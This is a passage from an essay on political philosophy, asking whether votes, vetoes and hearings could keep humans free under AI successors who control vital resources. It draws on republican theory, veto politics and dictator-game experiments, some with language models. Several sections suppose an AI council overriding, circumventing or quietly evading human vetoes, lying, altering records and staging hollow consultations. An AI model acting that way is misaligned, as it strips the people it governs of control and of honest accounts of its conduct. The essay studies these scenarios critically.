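Suppose the council diverts nothing at present, which is two tenths less than the humans' ideal. A diversion of four tenths would be two tenths more than their ideal, so they would accept anything up to that amount. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes.) The council knows this and proposes four tenths. The humans accept and end up no better off than before, while the council gets to divert four tenths of the river.

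Now suppose the council already diverts eight tenths. The humans would welcome any smaller figure and veto any larger one. But the council prefers eight tenths to anything smaller, so it proposes no change. The figure stays at eight tenths because the humans' veto, though absolute, can only block proposals.

| Tenths diverted now | What humans would accept | What the council proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
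| 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Only 2 | Nothing | 2 |
| 5 | 0 to 5 | Nothing | 5 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | Nothing | 8 |

A veto protects the status quo, whatever it is. It can stop a full river from being drained, but it doesn't help against harm already under way. If AI successors took power before granting humans a veto, they could first make all the changes they wanted and then honestly promise to make no more without human consent.

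More surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that the humans do better if the council already diverts one tenth than if it diverts nothing. They lose less by refusing, so the council can't ask for as much. Romer and Rosenthal found the same with taxes. Most voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting the budget then doesn't leave them with no service at all.

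School budgets in Oregon provide some evidence that the fallback matters this much in practice. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the fallback at the previous year's spending or above. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to pass large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

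Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law puts the fallback beyond the setter's control, but the council might be able to change it. If the council also maintained the flood banks, it could neglect them until the undiverted river flooded the farms every spring, and the farmers might then welcome a diversion of six tenths. So people who can veto new projects also need some protection against neglect of existing ones.

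The model also assumes that the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept. Real farmers might bluff, and turn down four tenths in the hope of getting three. A council that understood people well would probably see through this. The farmers would do better to bind themselves in advance, for instance with a rule that no representative may consent to more than two tenths. The council would then propose two tenths, since the alternative would be none.

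A veto would protect the humans from a council that keeps making new proposals until it gets what it wants. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a setter who can keep making proposals to a voting legislature, tailoring each to the results of earlier votes. The setter eventually gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters look ahead. This result requires a condition on the voters' preferences that many settings meet, including the division of a fixed sum. The setter never needs the same majority twice, so humans who had only their ten votes could lose at every step. Humans with a veto can refuse every step, so no series of votes can leave them worse off than when it began. This is probably the strongest argument for adding a veto to guaranteed seats.

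### Consent that expires

Changing the fallback would partly solve the eight-tenths problem. If the constitution says that every diversion lapses after five years unless the humans renew it, and that the river then returns to its natural course, the council can no longer keep its eight tenths by doing nothing. At renewal, the humans can choose between a full river and whatever the council offers, so the council proposes four tenths. If the constitution sets the fallback at two tenths instead, the humans get exactly what they want.

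A right for humans to make proposals would do much less. If the council could refuse their proposals, it would refuse any plan to divert less than eight tenths.

Expiry has a price. The council would be reluctant to build anything that depended on the river for longer than five years, including things that humans wanted. The farmers might also be tempted, every five years, to see how much the council would pay to keep the plants running. And the rule should cover only what the council takes, since a fallback that also cancelled the farmers' own water rights every five years would leave them begging for renewal. (All this supposes that someone will actually close the sluices when the permission ends, which is a separate problem.)

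### Blocked benefits and threats

Vetoes block good plans as well as bad ones. In Lebanon, politicians have used them to stop electoral reforms meant to curb corruption. In Northern Ireland, 30 members of the Assembly can use a "petition of concern" to demand a vote that needs support from both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The petition was intended to protect each community's vital interests.

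Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* sorts many of them by subject. Nine concerned the Irish language and four concerned flags, which seem close to the two communities' identity. But 19 concerned welfare reform, seven planning reform and five same-sex marriage. Parties with a veto have a reason to call more and more of what they dislike a threat to their vital interests, and the people of the region would have the same reason.

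Blocking a good plan does the most harm to people who have no say in the veto. If the diversion would also supply drinking water to a human town beyond the hills, the farmers' refusal would deprive the townspeople of that water. Giving the veto to "humans" as a whole hides this kind of conflict, because somebody still has to decide which humans speak for the rest.

Veto holders can also use a veto as leverage in unrelated disputes. In Northern Ireland, the largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party can each bring down the power-sharing government by walking out. The Democratic Unionist Party did so in 2022 to protest against post-Brexit trading arrangements, and the Assembly stayed shut until early 2024. For about 15 months of that time, health and schools had no local ministers, though the dispute had nothing to do with them.

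Bargaining of this kind is sometimes welcome. The farmers might get their reservoir only because the council needs their consent to a diversion. It is harder to defend a region that vetoes repairs to a distant power station until the council builds it a concert hall. The difference seems to be whether the plan would burden the people vetoing it.

Deadlock could also shut humans out of government in an AI-run order. While Northern Ireland's government was suspended, civil servants kept services going and a minister in London took some decisions. If a human veto halted shared government on the river, the AI successors would keep running the pumps and power lines, but without human input. Humans should therefore be wary of any veto whose use suspends the institutions they sit in.

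### Would a veto dominate AI persons?

The objections so far concern bad uses of a veto. Republicans must also answer one that applies even if humans use the veto wisely or never use it. If AI successors are persons with a claim to equal standing, a broad human veto would subject them to a power they don't control. They could carry out their common projects only as long as humans let them.

The argument about the kind master applies here too, with humans as the master. Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, also insists that protection against domination must be equal, and quotes a character in Cicero who says that freedom that isn't equal throughout "isn't liberty at all". A council could quote the same line to object to ten humans holding up 900 million AI citizens. Levy and O'Flynn raise a milder version of this worry about human societies,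 that reserving vetoes for certain communities seems to make their votes count for more than other people's.

A human veto could harm AI persons even though it only blocks changes, because the present arrangements might be terrible for some of them. If AI persons in an overheating plant need river water to go on running, a human refusal could end their lives. The agenda-setter model has already shown that a veto offers little comfort when it protects a bad status quo, and AI persons could be harmed by such a veto too.

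A better reply is to limit what the veto covers. A patient can refuse an operation for any reason, and nobody thinks she dominates the surgeon. Her refusal protects her own body and leaves the surgeon free to do most other things. A human veto over moving people out of their homes is similar. A veto over every use of the river would reach much further, because humans could use it to block projects that didn't threaten anyone's home.

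AI persons could also have vetoes over matters vital to them, such as the deletion or alteration of their minds. Neither group would then have a privilege that the other lacked. Humans would give up very little, since the AI successors run the machinery and humans could hardly alter them against their will anyway.

The objection is strongest where humans and AI persons both vitally need the same thing, and limiting the veto's scope doesn't settle those cases. It would be fairer to let AI persons appeal against a human veto that did them grave harm. The humans would then have to give reasons for the veto, and would lose some of the advantage that made it attractive. That seems right when someone else would die because of their refusal. Allowing appeals against all vetoes would be a bad rule, because the council would appeal every time and would usually argue better.

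### Which subjects suit a veto?

A veto works best where the status quo is tolerable and the proposed change would be grave and hard to undo. Any harm from the change should fall mainly on the people who hold the veto. They should also be able to recognise a proposal the veto covers without understanding the forecasts behind it, because they may not know when to use a veto that depends on expert judgement.

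| Subject | Suitable veto | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving people out of their homes | Absolute | The harm is grave and easy to recognise |
| Drinking water and the minimum summer flow | Absolute, with an appeal for AI persons whose lives depend on the water | Everyone can see the mark on the bridge |
| Changes to human seats, appeals or vetoes | Absolute | Humans would need these to resist later changes |
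| Diversions that leave the minimum flow intact | Suspensive | Others may have a fair claim to the water, and a delay gives time to bargain |
| Flood emergencies | None, but a short time limit and a review afterwards | Waiting could cost lives |
| How AI successors store their backups | None | Humans are hardly affected |
| A diversion already under way | None, but permission that expires | There is no new proposal to refuse |

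People who design vetoes for divided societies disagree about whether to use a list like this. Some want each community to state its vital interests in advance. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* argues against fixed lists, because interests change, constitutions are hard to amend, and each side will try to make its list as long as possible. It argues instead for requiring a community to justify its veto in terms that others could reasonably accept, with human rights law as a guide. Northern Ireland moved in this direction in 2020, when the parties agreed that every petition must state its grounds and lead to 14 days of consideration. Nobody submitted a petition in the next two years, and then the government collapsed, so the new rules have hardly been tested.

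Levy and O'Flynn would add an umpire to decide whether a veto is valid. They take their standards from the proportionality tests that courts use in rights cases to judge, broadly, whether a measure does more harm than its purpose justifies. They admit that umpires can be very controversial. Bosnia has an international High Representative who can impose decisions when local parties fail to agree, and there are serious doubts about who holds him to account.

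The case for a justification test is weaker in an AI-run order. Unionists and nationalists can argue with each other on roughly equal terms, but the farmers would have to justify themselves against a council that could out-argue them before almost any umpire. They would be safer with a short fixed list of matters they could veto without giving reasons, except where AI lives are at stake. A suspensive veto could cover everything else that seriously affected them. It would be reasonable to ask for reasons for that veto, since it would only delay a decision.

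*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar veto for present-day AI, which would let researchers and affected communities stop military uses of AI research. The veto would apply only when a case crossed thresholds set in advance, and it would come with collective decisions, appeals and protection against retaliation. The paper's evidence is thin, and its toy model assumes that a veto is fully enforceable once it exists. But protection against retaliation is a useful addition to the list for the river, because a council that respected every veto could still punish the farmers for using one by cutting their electricity.

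The council and the farmers would still argue about whether a particular plan was on the list. For example, a plan to "modernise" a village might empty it within ten years without ordering anyone to leave, and the two sides could disagree about whether that counted as "moving" the village. The rules could let the farmers' veto stand until a tribunal decided that the plan fell outside the list, so that the village stayed where it was during the dispute.

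## Can a voice that nobody can enforce prevent domination?

Seats, appeals and vetoes work only if the council obeys the rules that create them. Suppose it does. The farmers veto the diversion, a tribunal upholds the veto, and the council leaves the river alone. It has respected every such ruling for twenty years because it thinks it should. But it operates the sluices, and nobody could stop it from opening them. Are the farmers free of its power?

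Republicans have a short argument that they are not:

1. AI successors have the power to interfere in choices that matter to humans.
2. That power dominates humans unless humans control it.
3. Rights to contest decisions give humans control only if something makes the AI successors comply when they would rather not.
4. Nothing would make them comply with a human objection when they would rather not.
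5. So rights to contest decisions do not stop AI successors from dominating humans.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to doubt. Someone could also accept the conclusion but deny that it is bad news.

### Hostage to reason

Premise 3 is close to Pettit's own view. He wrote in 1997 that a decision need not be arbitrary if people can "more or less effectively contest" it. Sparrow, who quotes the passage, makes the same point by saying that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government listens to reason if it justifies its decisions in terms that citizens accept. It is hostage to reason if citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it. The council on the river listens as well as anyone could ask, but the farmers cannot stop it.

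Sparrow thinks humans would lose the last check on a ruler, the ability to overthrow it, since the literature on superintelligence takes for granted that such systems could outwit attempts to limit them. Even if the AI asked people what they wanted and did it, they would still live only by its permission. Sparrow draws on AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers in control "might decide to keep us as pets". He expects people in that position to spend their lives trying to please the machines, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

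The farmers' right to object has the same weakness as their right to the water. If the council could abolish the tribunal tomorrow, the farmers can appeal only as long as the council lets them, just as a kind master's slave has free afternoons only as long as his master allows it. A constitutional ban on abolishing the tribunal doesn't help, because the council could ignore it.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He was thinking mainly of agreements between subjects, who need a sovereign to hold them to their promises. But he saw that nobody could hold the sovereign to a promise in the same way. If a sovereign made a covenant with his people and they accused him of breaking it, no judge could settle the dispute, and it would be decided by force. Hobbes accepted this for the sake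 of peace. In a society run by AI successors, any charter of human rights would likewise be a promise that humans could not force the AIs to keep.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a situation much like an AI-run order, except that humans were the stronger party. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and that they could own nothing against our will. He wrote that "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", and the farmers likewise keep their river only by permission.

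Hume's claim is stronger than Pettit's. Pettit would say that the farmers have a just complaint about the council's power even if they can't do anything about it. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful between parties who are roughly equal, so they would not apply between the council and the farmers. Many readers take the passage as a reason to doubt his theory of justice. It also gives a reason not to rely on gentle treatment, since Hume says Europeans imagined themselves to be this far above the native peoples of the Americas and threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice.

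### Who enforces the enforcers?

Premise 3 may require something that nobody has ever had. When a farmer wins a case against a human government, the bailiffs carry out the judgment because the police would back them. The police answer to the government, and the government gives way because the public wouldn't accept anything else. Enforcement ultimately depends on people who could do otherwise and choose not to, and if their choice isn't enough to prevent domination, then nobody has ever been free.

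Simpson develops this worry into an argument that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him alone, though any two could do it together. Simpson argues that the slave still lives by their joint permission and would still be wise to stay on their good side. His real-life example is a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well against caste rules. If every villager has sincerely rejected caste, the Dalit does this without thinking of danger. But the villagers could still change their minds and attack him together, and only their convictions stop them.

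The law can't solve this, because Pettit wants the people to control the state that enforces the law. People who are strong enough together to control a state are strong enough to overpower any one of them. So either the state dominates its citizens or they dominate one another. Simpson concludes that republicans should stop demanding external checks. If freedom is possible at all, it must be possible among people who could hurt you but are kept from doing so by their civic virtue.

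Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that most groups who might gang up on someone don't yet have the power to do so. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her if they acted together. Even if two of them wanted to, each would need to know that the other did, and they would need a plan for where to meet. In a healthy society they would struggle to coordinate like this, because anyone who sounds out a neighbour about an assault runs a serious risk.

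Lovett and Pettit call a group that already meets these conditions a capable team, and they think only capable teams dominate. The white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century could be one, if each knew that the others would help to throw out a Black customer. A people can also be a capable team against its government and not against its own members. In a robust democracy everyone knows that protesters against an unconstitutional act will find support, whereas someone who tried to rouse the same crowd against a random individual would meet condemnation. (Simpson answered in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).)

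This defence of republican freedom among humans counts against republican freedom for humans under AI. An AI successor could ask all the others in a second whether they would act together, and if they were copies of one system it would already know their answer. A governing council is already an organised agent with standing procedures, so its members need no secret meeting to coordinate. Even if the farmers knew that they would all march against the council and had a plan for doing it, they could not stop the pumps. Lovett and Pettit discuss how people come to act together, and assume that a people acting together can make a government back down. They also agree with Simpson that self-restraint by the powerful would not remove domination.

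If Simpson is right instead, humans could be free under AI successors of steady enough virtue. They could use the veto to tell a virtuous council what they wanted, but their freedom would not come from it. Virtue protects humans better when many separate minds would have to lose it before an abuse could happen. Suppose an abuse needs twenty officials to cooperate, and each would go along with a probability of one half. All twenty would agree about once in a million times if they decided independently, but half the time if they were copies that always decided alike.

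Simpson's argument counts against a very strict reading of premise 3. An island community of two hundred people in a country of sixty million could never overthrow its government, but republicans wouldn't usually say that the government dominates the islanders, as long as enough other citizens would take their side. So the people who object don't have to be the ones who can enforce the objection. Lovett and Pettit mention that some republicans accept control by allies, or by well-designed legal constraints, in place of control by the people affected.

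The farmers might therefore need no force if other AI successors would reliably stop the council on their behalf. On Pettit's stricter view, the farmers would also need a share in directing those allies. Otherwise the allies would be masters too, even if they were kind and protected the farmers from the council.

### A ruler that cannot want to

Under Premise 1, AI successors have the power to interfere. But someone can have the power to do something and still be unable to bring himself to do it. Simpson reports in a note that Pettit makes a small allowance for this: a check inside a person's own mind can count if it disables him in the way a phobia does. If AI successors had something like a phobia of overriding a valid human veto, the veto might prevent domination even if humans could not enforce it.

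Sparrow considers AI that could never want to act against human interests, and admits that the idea pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He thinks humans would still be subject to the AI's whims if it merely happened never to want this, so it would have to be incapable of wanting it. He doubts whether a system with fixed limits on its desires would be an agent, and so genuinely intelligent. He also doubts whether humans could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He thinks locked-in motives would be dangerous too, because the machine's fixed idea of human interests might differ from the humans' own.

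Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that an AI that could not want to be unfriendly might still be an agent. Decent people can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Luck also considers the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and free of irrational influences. Such a being always does what it knows to be best, so it can't have an immoral desire, but philosophers don't usually think this prevents it from being an agent.

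This seems right, but much depends on what the AI successors are unable to want. A council that could not want to harm humans might still divert the river because it believed humans would be better off in sixty years. It would weigh the farmers' objections as evidence, but it would remain a kind master with an unusually reliable character. To give the farmers control, the incapacity would have to be an inability to disregard a valid objection, so that their decisions determined what the council did.

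It also matters who chose the limits. Hamilton reports that Sparks and Jayaram, who think algorithms have no will of their own, still worry that one might "simply transmit the will of its creators". If a long-dissolved company had fixed the council's motives, the farmers would be living under that company's choices. Ulysses himself told his crew to tie him to the mast, and only until the ship had passed the Sirens. The farmers would likewise need some way to revise the limits, but AI successors might use it to remove them.

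Someone with a phobia of spiders can still pay a neighbour to collect them. Similarly, a council that could not open the sluices over a veto might build a new planner without the inhibition, or persuade itself that the veto was invalid. The incapacity would have to rule out all such workarounds, and nobody has yet shown how to build a system that has it. If somebody did, such a system would be the best reason to think that a veto that nobody can enforce could prevent domination even on Pettit's terms.

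### Reputation

People often heed an objection they could ignore, because they care what others will think. If AI successors care about this too, premise 4 is false.

Pettit sees public disapproval as a check that depends on nobody's permission. As Simpson quotes him, people who are disposed to approve and disapprove become "non-intentional sources of enforcement", because they think less of a cheat, and the cheat minds, without anyone deciding to. In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), Geoffrey Brennan and Pettit suppose that such penalties may be enough to sustain a norm. Simpson disagrees, saying that disapproval prevents some theft but hardly all of it, and even less murder. Norms therefore also need material penalties, which somebody has to decide to impose. He adds that machines may perhaps become "sources of unintentional protection", but that people are not.

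He presumably had machines in mind as guards rather than rulers. Reputation could restrain machine rulers only if they cared about it. Humans care because they are social animals, but AI successors would care only if their training or design had made them, and they might be able to remove that concern. They might also care more about one another's opinion than the farmers'. In that case, a human objection could still work indirectly, by showing other AI successors that the council had broken its word.

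Concern for reputation is better than kindness in one respect, because it can stop a council from taking the water even when the council wants it as much as ever. A kind council complies because it has stopped wanting the water or cares more about the farmers' happiness. Fear of disgrace is therefore a weak form of enforcement. But it depends on others finding out, so a council that would be ashamed to break a veto openly might break one in secret. A very persuasive council could also talk the farmers out of disapproving. And if the council could turn off its concern for reputation whenever it became inconvenient, the farmers would again depend on the council choosing not to.

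### How likely, or how well protected?

Premise 2 assumes the republican view of freedom. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a rival account, often called pure negative freedom. As Moen explains in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2024), on this account others make you unfree to do something only by making it physically impossible, which includes cases where they would stop you if you tried. A farmer who never thinks of shutting the intake to the computing plants is still unfree to do it if the council's guards would stop her.

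Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede an implication of their view, which is that a slave loses little freedom if his master is very unlikely to interfere with him. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but spends his days foraging and meditating. According to Simpson, Kramer thinks that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. Simpson remarks that the example doesn't make republican freedom impossible for us, because our world has no gentle giants. A world run by well-meaning AI successors would have such beings, so Simpson's reason wouldn't apply there.

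Carter's *Social Power and Negative Freedom* starts from a similar intuition, that some kinds of power over people may leave their freedom intact. But he and Kramer need not oppose the farmers' veto. Carter (2008) explains in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that they disagreed with republicans about the meaning of freedom, not about whether republican policies were acceptable.

Republicans take probability into account too. Lovett and Pettit say that protection should make non-interference as probable as possible in every situation that might arise, including those in which the powerful party wants to interfere, however unlikely those are.

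| | Chance each year that the council wants to override the farmers | Chance that it succeeds if it wants to | Chance of interference each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voice | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Hearings, no enforcement | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| No hearings, an enforceable right | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The hearings persuade the council to give up most of its bad plans, while the enforceable right usually blocks them without changing what the council wants. In both cases, if the chance of interference each year is independent of other years, the farmers have about a 60 per cent chance of going fifty years without interference, compared with 8 per cent if they have no voice. On a simple version of Carter and Kramer's account, the two arrangements are equally good for freedom. On Pettit's account, the hearings give the farmers no control, because the council can still carry out any plan it wants to.

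Both views have awkward implications. If only the likelihood of interference matters, people can become freer through flattery, which Pettit calls "liberation by ingratiation". But if protection matters, somebody has to decide how much is enough, because nobody can have complete protection against everyone. Moen argues that any account of freedom has to trade off protection against non-interference, since a guard protects one person by restricting others. He concludes that pure negative freedom is clearly possible and that republican freedom might be, but that its demand for protection is too vague to be sure.

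Pettit's rough standard is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sparrow doubts that looking into a superintelligence's CCTV cameras would reassure anyone. The test's vagueness matters less on the river than in a human democracy, because the farmers fall short of any plausible threshold if the council succeeds every time it wants to override them.

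Domination also comes in degrees, which depend on more than how often the council would succeed. It is more severe when the choices at stake are more important or the powerful party can interfere more easily. Hamilton quotes Pettit's complaint about a doorkeeper who can close a door "more or less without cost". A veto that nobody can enforce could make the council's domination slightly less severe by making interference a little harder. To get round it, the council would have to break the constitution openly, abolish the procedure or lie, and the farmers might have some warning. As the capability gap widened, though, the council would find it easier to lie and make excuses.

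### Would domination by a friendly AI be bad?

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate humans, but questions whether they should mind. He points out that every reason Sparrow gives for fearing a friendly AI applies to God as well. People could not overthrow God or meet him as an equal, and his goodness would not put his power under their control. If Sparrow is right, anyone who values freedom should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to resist this conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but would like him to exist.

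Luck then describes two futures in which a friendly AI helps humans to create technologies that gradually corrupt them, until they decide to protect their luxury by attacking every alien civilisation that might threaten it. In the first future, the AI lets them do it because it can never act against human interests, while in the second it can, and it intervenes. Luck says the second future is better even though that AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want to be optimally free, which means being as free as possible while subject to a power that could stop them but interferes only when that is right. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents need some dominating power over their children to care for them properly, but should choose the least dominating arrangement they can.

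Luck's story gives a good reason to want someone to be able to stop an atrocity, but a weaker reason to want an uncontrolled ruler, because Pettit also thinks a state may stop people from harming others, provided that those subject to its power share control of it. The story also has little bearing on ordinary politics. The farmers aren't planning to attack anybody, and they want to keep the water in their river. An AI that tried to leave them as free as possible would presumably let them, unless someone else badly needed the water. But the council could describe the diversion as a case where interference was right, and the farmers could not enforce a different view.

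The comparison with parents also has limits, as Luck admits, because children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not. Children also grow up, whereas humans would never outgrow their AI successors. But the idea of the least dominating arrangement could still help people who can't escape domination, because it would require the council to have a good reason for every power it kept. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

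Luck finds some support in Pettit, who described the institutions of a good republic in 1997 and then worried that they might be unattainable, and that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain them. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuition about such beings may run counter to Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be merely rhetorical. The remark probably supports Luck less than he hopes, because Pettit was asking who could keep a republic's institutions working. Incorruptible machines might make excellent judges and clerks in a republic whose people controlled them, but it doesn't follow that they could rule without that control and leave people free.

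Sparrow concludes that if superintelligent AI is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all, but that advice would come too late for the people on the river.

### The answer depends on what freedom is

Some critics of republicanism think the kind master's slave suffers from something other than a lack of freedom. Simpson credits Niko Kolodny with showing that the real problem is subordination, which means having a lower social standing than someone else. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks the powerful can avoid subordinating others if they are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. On that view, if a council was firmly committed to respecting human vetoes, its relation to the farmers might be acceptable even if it could break the commitment.

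| Account | What matters | Can a voice without enforcement provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | The people share control of the power over them, whatever its holder wants | No, unless the ruler is incapable of disregarding an objection |
| Republicans who accept control by laws or allies | Something outside the ruler reliably constrains it | No, but the enforcement need not come from humans |
| Simpson | Those who could interfere have enough virtue not to | Not by itself, though it can guide virtuous rulers |
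| Carter and Kramer | Others are unlikely to prevent what people might do | Partly, if it makes interference less likely |
| Kolodny | Nobody has a lower standing than anyone else | Perhaps, if the ruler is firmly committed to respecting it |

The argument against unenforced voice is therefore strong on republican assumptions and much weaker on others. Luck raises the possibility that Pettit is right about what freedom is, but that people should still sometimes accept less of it.

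Even if the farmers can't settle which account is right, they have reason to ask for enforcement, because it would help them under each one.

### What else a voice is good for

Voice can have value even where it does nothing to prevent domination, for instance by improving decisions. A farmer may know that one channel silts up every August, and a council that listens to her will make a better plan. This benefit might shrink as AI successors became more capable, because a council that could predict every objection would learn little from a hearing.

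A hearing can also show respect. When the council answers the farmers' objections, it treats them as people to whom it owes reasons. This is better than ruling them in silence, even if the council knew in advance what they would say. But if nothing ever changes, the farmers may find the explanations harder to bear than silence.

Human members of the council can leave a record of their dissent, which might also matter later if the AI successors disagreed among themselves or came to regret what they had done. The farmers should keep their own paper copy, since the council could alter its archives.

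Voice may also keep people in practice for a time when they have more power. Lovett and Pettit point out that a society's shared memories of successful protest can help people work out how to resist later abuses. Farmers who had held meetings and chosen spokesmen for decades would be better prepared than farmers who had given up. But if the council had granted all their past requests out of kindness, they would have no successful resistance to remember.

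## What has happened where people had a voice but no power to enforce it?

Nobody has lived under AI successors, so nobody knows how they would treat human objections they were free to ignore. But people have often dealt with a stronger party that had to hear them without having to obey. Economists have set up this situation in laboratories, and several governments and one very large company have written it into their rules.

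### Asking for a share

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between himself and another player, who must accept whatever is left. A purely selfish divider would keep everything, but many people give something. The recipient normally says nothing, but in *Voice Matters in a Dictator Game*, Yamamori, Kato and colleagues (2004) let the recipient speak before the money was divided.

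They used 39 pairs of students at the University of Tokyo, with 1,000 yen for each pair. The recipient could state the smallest share she was willing to receive or stay silent, and her request did not bind anyone. Each divider wrote down beforehand what he would give in response to silence and to every possible request, in steps of 100 yen. The raw data in the paper's appendix give these results for some of the requests:

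| Request | Average gift | Dividers who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126 yen | 69% |
| 0 yen | 33 yen | 82% |
| 300 yen | 218 yen | 26% |
| 500 yen | 315 yen | 26% |
| 700 yen | 238 yen | 38% |
| 1,000 yen | 172 yen | 64% |

Asking for half brought recipients two and a half times as much as silence did, and 19 of the 39 recipients asked for half. Seven dividers gave nothing whatever the request, but each of the other 32 adjusted the gift to it. Even economic theories that allow for generosity imply that a request the recipient cannot enforce should make no difference.

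The requests probably worked because both players saw an equal split as fair. About two-fifths of the dividers met requests for up to half, but beyond that they gave less the more the recipient asked for, as if to punish greed. The council and the farmers have no such obvious standard, since nobody can say what half of a river's August flow is worth to a computing plant.

Most dividers who gave anything gave exactly what the recipient asked for, at least when the request was for no more than half. When she asked for 100 yen, 27 of the 39 gave her that amount. A persuasive council could exploit this by talking the farmers into asking for very little and then granting it in full, so that its record would show it listening to them.

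### Answering back

In *Anticipated verbal feedback induces altruistic behavior* (2008), Ellingsen and Johannesson moved the message to the end of the experiment. Each divider, a student in Stockholm, received 120 Swedish kronor (about 16 US dollars) and left some, all or none of it in an envelope for the recipient. The recipient could then send back an anonymous note in 85 pairs, but not in another 53. Because the note came after the division, it could affect the amount only if the divider thought about it in advance.

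Dividers who expected a note gave 34 per cent of the money on average, compared with 25 per cent for those who did not. The share who gave nothing fell from 42 to 21 per cent, and the share who split it equally rose from 30 to 48 per cent. Ellingsen and Johannesson think the dividers wanted to avoid shame and feel some pride, though they did not measure anyone's emotions.

They also compared the result with an earlier experiment on similar students, in which recipients could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Offers there also averaged about 35 per cent. The prospect of an angry note therefore seems to have influenced offers about as much, on average, as the power to reject them. The comparison is loose because the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two experiments.

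The average also does not show what happened to the 18 recipients who opened an empty envelope. All of them wrote back and 17 expressed disapproval, often in foul language, but none of the 18 received any money. One threatened force, writing "I'll come looking for you", though nobody could have carried out the threat.

A similar experiment by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found a weaker effect. They asked recipients to avoid foul or threatening language and did not require dividers to read the notes. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest that these differences explain the weaker effect, which seems plausible. If so, voice has less effect when people in power can choose not to listen.

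### Language models as dividers

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models as the divider, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, with up to 100 answers from each model in each setting. Most of the models usually split the money equally. A review of earlier experiments found that human dividers give away about 28 per cent on average.

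This is less encouraging for the farmers than it sounds, because the money was imaginary and the models gave up nothing by being generous. Their answers also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Several models became markedly more generous under the long prompt that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses for its own model. Gemini gave away far more when the researchers wrote "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin". Who wrote the instructions would therefore matter a great deal to anyone receiving a share from such a model, and the farmers on the river would not be the ones writing them.

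The recipients in that experiment had no chance to say anything. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) is slightly more relevant to pleas, because it tested whether emotion changes how much a model gives. Reasoning models gave more when the researchers induced sadness in them, while other models responded less consistently. A sad enough story might therefore lead an AI divider to give more. But farmers who depended on keeping the council sympathetic would be in much the same position as the kind master's slave.

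*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) adds a plea. One model raises money for a particular person in need, and may not threaten or deceive. Another holds the money and is told to give if it thinks that is reasonable, but to put keeping the money first. This is closer to the farmers' situation, but the instructions set in advance how reluctant the holder should be. A better test would use human recipients, give the model something it had reason to keep, and compare its decisions with and without a message.

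### Content without control

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, studied how having a voice affects people. They gave 179 students a work target for a routine task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and the rest not at all.

Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. The usual explanation for the rest is that people take a hearing as a sign that they are respected members of the group.

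If the council does respect the farmers, this is a benefit. But the same finding shows how a council could make people content with very little effort. It could decide on the diversion in private, hold a courteous hearing the following week, and expect the region to think better of the procedure. The farmers would have no more control than before, and a survey of their opinions would make the council look better than it was.

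In experiments in the 1970s, Robert Folger and his colleagues found that having a voice could leave people more resentful than having none if the result was bad and their peers also called it unfair. They named this the frustration effect. Talking to one another therefore gives people some protection against being placated by empty hearings. A council that cared most about keeping people content would have a reason to hear each household separately.

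### Advice in Finnish firms

Finnish workers have had a voice for decades, whereas the students had one for an afternoon. A law that took effect in 1991 gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management, and left each firm and its workers to negotiate the form. If they failed to agree, the workers could take a fifth of the seats on a board or management group, but the firm chose which body. The representatives had no say there over wages, strikes or the appointment of managers.

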